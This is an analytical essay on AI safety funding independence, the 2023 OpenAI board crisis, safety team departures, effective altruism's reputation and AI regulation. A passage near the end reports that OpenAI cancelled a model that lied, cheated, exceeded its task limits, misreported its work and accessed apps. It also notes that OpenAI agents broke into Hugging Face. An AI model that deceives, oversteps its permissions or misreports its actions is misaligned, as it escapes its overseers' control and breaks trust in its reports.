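Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He calls Anthropic's staff smart and morally motivated, expects most of them to keep their pledges, and would be very enthusiastic if they spent the money on improving their own industry. But he thinks they will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without "accountability mechanisms for the whole industry".

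Some effective altruists share this worry. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main donors to the groups overseeing that company. A commenter there, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors from the industry would hesitate to "bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suited their interests. Groups that want to stop or slow the companies would be the most likely to miss out on funding. Elmore has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund PauseAI US because it serves Anthropic's interests. The predicted pattern could appear without anyone acting in bad faith, since people who work at Anthropic are unlikely to think that a campaign to shut it down is the best use of their money.

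In the Semafor interview, which TNW quotes, Berger said that paying for safeguards is "a really natural role for philanthropy" because government will not move as fast, and that "you don't necessarily want" the companies to regulate themselves. The American and British AI institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and he sees donors as filling the gap until regulators are ready. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point about speed, since Redwood already had experienced people whom OpenAI could call in.

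His argument for having donors pay is a good one, and it works well for a fortune from Facebook. It works less well for one from Anthropic, because a gift from an Anthropic founder brings back some of the self-regulation he wants to avoid. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but his organisation is looking for new donors, and many are now coming from Anthropic.

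A common fund could meet both men's concerns if all the leading companies had to pay into it in proportion to their size, and a body that none of them controlled chose the assessors. An assessor could then criticise Anthropic without risking its income, because Anthropic would have to keep paying. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project already takes money from several AI companies, but their contributions are voluntary and pay for research, not inspections. A compulsory fund would probably need a law, and governments move slowly, as Berger noted. Until such a fund exists, an assessor that wants no money from Anthropic's early investors has to do without both of SFF's funders and most of Coefficient Giving's budget.

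## Did the OpenAI crisis set AI safety back?

None of OpenAI's three independent directors owned shares in the company, which is the kind of independence outside assessors now want, but they still could not make their decision last. Their defeat may have weakened safety work inside OpenAI, damaged effective altruism's reputation, or reduced AI safety's influence elsewhere. Any of these harms could have occurred without the others. For example, OpenAI could have neglected safety while legislators took it more seriously.

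### Safety work inside OpenAI

In March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review, Altman regained his board seat and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. All three had experience with large organisations, and none was known for work on AI risk or for a post in effective altruism. A commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* thought Altman had "gained a very strong grip on OpenAI", though he had badly damaged his reputation in the process.

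The new board created a committee that could delay a model's release over safety concerns, which the old board had lacked. This gave the board a much more precise tool than dismissing the chief executive. The committee had this power from September 2024 and was chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who had joined the board that summer.

The research staff fared worse. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date. Sutskever reportedly never returned to this work after the crisis. He and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that over the past few months, a period after Altman's return, his team had been "sailing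 against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Many others left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, estimated in August that OpenAI had about 16 people working mainly on AGI safety, down from about 30. In October OpenAI also closed the team that advised it on its readiness for AGI. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that such teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. The superalignment team was not independent, because it got its chips from executives who also needed chips for their products.

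The crisis explains Sutskever's departure better than it explains the others. He had voted to remove Altman, who then returned, and his team lost the one leader who had also sat on the board. But Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so he might have left anyway. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left about three years before the crisis, and ChatGPT's success would have increased the pressure to put products first whoever sat on the board. The crisis probably sped up a split that was already coming, and it left the people who cared most about long-term safety with less bargaining power.

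The crisis may also have influenced OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Four directors had put investors' money at risk in an afternoon, which gave investors good reason to want a different arrangement. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce charity law. Under the final agreement, the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars, and would probably have had to offer investors ordinary shares even without the crisis.

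In 2026 OpenAI cancelled a major release on safety grounds. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better than the previous one at working without human help. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the limits of its task, and the other tested how it reported what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short.

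That month OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors will publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

There is little reason to credit either step to the events of 2023. OpenAI cancelled the model only two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that break-in is a much more direct explanation. Anthropic, which had no boardroom crisis, gave six METR staff similar access in October. The assessors do address the old directors' main complaint, that they could not rely on what Altman told them, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI had that complaint in mind. These steps show that OpenAI could still act on a bad test result after the losses of 2024, but they are weak evidence about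 whether it still does as much long-term research as the superalignment team would have done.

### The movement's reputation

Few Americans had an opinion of effective altruism that the crisis could change. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* describes a survey from 6 October 2023, six weeks before Altman's removal, which found that about 16 per cent of adults would claim to have heard of the movement. That fell to 1 to 3 per cent after the researchers checked whether people understood the term. The checks matter because people also claim to have heard of things that don't exist. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in its later surveys that 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers made up.

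The table puts the main surveys in order. The crisis falls between the third and fourth rows.

| Dates | Who answered | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, after FTX failed | Members of the movement | – | Average satisfaction of 6.99 out of 10 |
| November 2022 to February 2023 | Students who had encountered the movement | 233 | 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried |
| October 2023 | US adults | – | 1–3% knew of the movement |
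| December 2023 to January 2024 | Members | 398 | Average satisfaction of 6.77 |
| July to September 2024 | US adults | 4,890 | 1–2% knew of it; of these, 51–70% were positive and 22–38% negative |
| 2024, full survey | Members | About 2,000 | Average satisfaction of 7.11 |
| February to April 2025 | US adults | About 5,600 | 1–2% knew of it; of these, 65–70% were positive and 20–28% negative |

Awareness of effective altruism hardly changed. The ranges for attitudes come from a strict and a loose test of whether someone really knew of the movement. In *Pulse 2024*, attitudes were less favourable under the strict test, at 51 per cent positive and 38 per cent negative. But fewer than 1 per cent of the sample passed it, at most about 50 people, so the apparent improvement by 2025 could easily be chance. There is also no good figure for attitudes just before the crisis. The pollster YouGov found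 81 per cent approval that autumn among people who said they knew the movement, but most of them probably didn't know it.

The student survey and a May 2023 poll of university group organisers both predate the crisis. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, the organisers rated their worry about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10, and the only two who mentioned FTX said they had seen no effect. The later evidence about students is anecdotal. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania. The name evidently still attracts some students, though the club must have lapsed before it was revived.

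The best evidence comes from a survey of the movement's own members, reported in Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*. The survey began on 11 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return, and 304 of its 398 respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community. Of those 304, about 40 (13 per cent) said FTX was a very important reason, and about 12 (4 per cent) said the same of OpenAI. The true gap may be wider, because FTX had collapsed more than a year earlier and people tend to give recent events too much weight. More people named leadership, or the way the movement chooses its causes, than either scandal.

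Average satisfaction was 0.22 points lower than soon after FTX failed, but that interval covers a year of bad news, including allegations of mistreatment at another organisation in the movement. The recovery to 7.11 in the full 2024 survey may be partly due to who answered, because the smaller survey recruited some people through the Effective Altruism Forum, and they were less satisfied than those recruited by email. Neither survey could reach many people who had left the movement in disgust.

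The collapse of FTX makes the effect of the OpenAI crisis very hard to isolate. *EA Survey 2022* recorded a fall in satisfaction from 7.26 in 2020 to 6.95 among those who answered after the exchange failed. Another 0.41-point fall appeared among members whom Rethink Priorities matched between its surveys of late 2022 and December 2023, but their answers were about a year apart, too long to tie the fall to one event. The effect of the FTX collapse was easier to measure, because 951 members rated their satisfaction both before and after it, and 43 per cent of them gave a lower rating afterwards. The matched surveys are the nearest equivalent for the OpenAI crisis. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried only two weeks before Altman's removal, so a useful baseline survey would have had to take place in that fortnight.

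The press also covered the two stories together. Three days after Altman's removal, Fortune (2023) compared him with Bankman-Fried and noted that both their companies had a link to effective altruism. Someone who learned of the movement from such an article could not have said later which scandal had put them off. Rethink Priorities found in 2025 that people who had heard of FTX rated the movement more than a point lower than people who had not, but it did not report the same comparison for the fight at OpenAI.

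National surveys also miss the people whose opinions matter most to AI safety. A sample of 5,000 adults will include almost no congressional staff, machine learning professors or investors in AI companies. These groups followed the crisis closely, and many had reason to take sides. The movement could have lost a good deal of standing among them without these surveys detecting it.

### Avoiding the name

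In Rethink Priorities' December 2023 survey of the movement's members, 31 per cent said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 15 per cent said they had temporarily stopped promoting the movement. Rethink Priorities asked about these changes because members had reported seeing them after FTX collapsed, so the OpenAI crisis can explain only part of them.

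Companies were already avoiding the effective altruism name before the crisis. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reports that in September 2023 OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists". Two months later, many technology reporters were writing about Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement. An organiser of the movement's Dutch branch said that sympathetic organisations had also told the branch they did not want to be publicly associated with it because of the name. The organiser added that the problem seemed worse in the United States.

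The Amodeis distanced themselves from effective altruism later, since it was in 2025 that Daniela said the term seemed outdated. By then, Anthropic had its own reasons to avoid the label, because Sacks and other critics were using it to portray the company as part of a lobby.

In September 2026 Berger told Semafor that the effective altruism label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point" and had "taken a lot of reputational hits", but he did not say which hits he meant. He still agreed with the goal of using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible, and said that Coefficient Giving funds much of the movement's infrastructure. The crisis probably gave people another reason to drop a name that FTX had already made awkward. When people drop the name, it is harder for outsiders to see who shares the movement's ideas, but this is only weak evidence that fewer people hold them.

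### Money, staff and law

AI safety as a field grew a great deal after the crisis.

| | Before or during 2023 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | – | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Full-time staff | About 400 in 2022 | About 1,100 in 2025 |
| Share of papers at the main machine learning conferences | 1% in 2022 | Over 8% in 2026 |
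| Government institutes | Britain and the US announced theirs in early November 2023 | Both survive, without "safety" in their names |
| Law | Biden's executive order of October 2023 | Trump revoked the order; the EU, California and New York passed laws |

The first row has no comparable earlier figure, but Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding those for evaluations, were already falling before the crisis. Meta's share price and the loss of FTX explain the tight budgets of those years better than events at OpenAI do.

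The field grew after the crisis, but it might have grown faster without it. Over the same years, models became much more capable, a new president took office, and Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth recovered. Any of these changes could hide a loss of influence. Comparing OpenAI with other companies would help a little. Anthropic and Google DeepMind went through the same boom without a boardroom fight, so if safety researchers' share of all research staff fell only at OpenAI after 2023, the crisis would be a more likely cause. Governments can't be compared in this way because they all saw the same news.

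People have drawn two opposite lessons from the crisis. The pessimistic view is that it discredited safety as a reason to restrain a company. Many investors and employees believed that the directors had acted out of fear of AI. The directors gave a different reason, but too late and too briefly to change that belief. The attempt to remove Sam Altman nearly destroyed OpenAI and collapsed within five days. Any director who now wants to delay a product can expect colleagues to cite that failure.

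Politics in early 2025 seemed to fit this view. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. But Vance argued that regulation could kill a young industry, and that companies asking for it might want to crush their competitors. He could have made the same argument if Altman had never been fired. Platformer reports that a year later, a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider, though its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. AI's capabilities seem to have influenced this administration more than the memory of the OpenAI crisis did.

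The other lesson is that a nonprofit board cannot restrain a company as valuable as OpenAI, so the law has to do it. During the crisis, Tallinn told Semafor that it showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He said this even though he was an early investor in Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust is another voluntary scheme. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies cannot govern themselves and need outside regulation, as Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports. Taylor and Summers, who had replaced them on the board, publicly rejected their account of what had happened at OpenAI.

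Legal writers reached similar conclusions. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, said the turmoil had highlighted "the shortcomings of self-regulation". McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, saw both the promise and the limits of OpenAI's structure, since the board could remove Altman but only briefly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that laws are needed even when a company behaves well. He credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but thinks no private company should make such a decision alone.

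In the week of the crisis, European negotiators were deciding whether the EU's AI Act should bind the developers of general-purpose models or leave them to codes of conduct, as France, Germany and Italy preferred. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that Altman's dismissal showed why Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements. The negotiators agreed to binding rules on 8 December. But the Parliament had wanted such rules since June, so the crisis gave Benifei an example to support a position he already held.

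In the United States, the crisis also led former OpenAI insiders to speak publicly about AI regulation. Toner testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, and Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, publicly supported a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that month. Pistor (2024) called the bill flawed but "the first substantial effort to hold developers accountable". California passed a narrower law the next year. In December 2025, Transformer reported that New York's governor wanted to replace the whole text of her state's bill with California's wording, and that a second attempt in Congress to override state AI laws had failed. By the 2026 midterms, both parties had candidates campaigning on AI. It is hard to find a point in this sequence where supporters of regulation lost a vote because people remembered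 what happened with the OpenAI board.

The second lesson fits the later record better, but it leaves out how badly the directors handled the removal. They gave no examples, prepared neither the staff nor Microsoft, and had no successor who wanted the job on their terms. A better-prepared board might have won, and people would now be citing OpenAI as proof that nonprofit control works. But even that board would have had no power outside the company, and almost the whole staff could threaten to take their knowledge to Microsoft. A law that covers every developer in a country would still apply to staff who moved to another developer there, although a company can lobby to weaken the law or move some of its work abroad.
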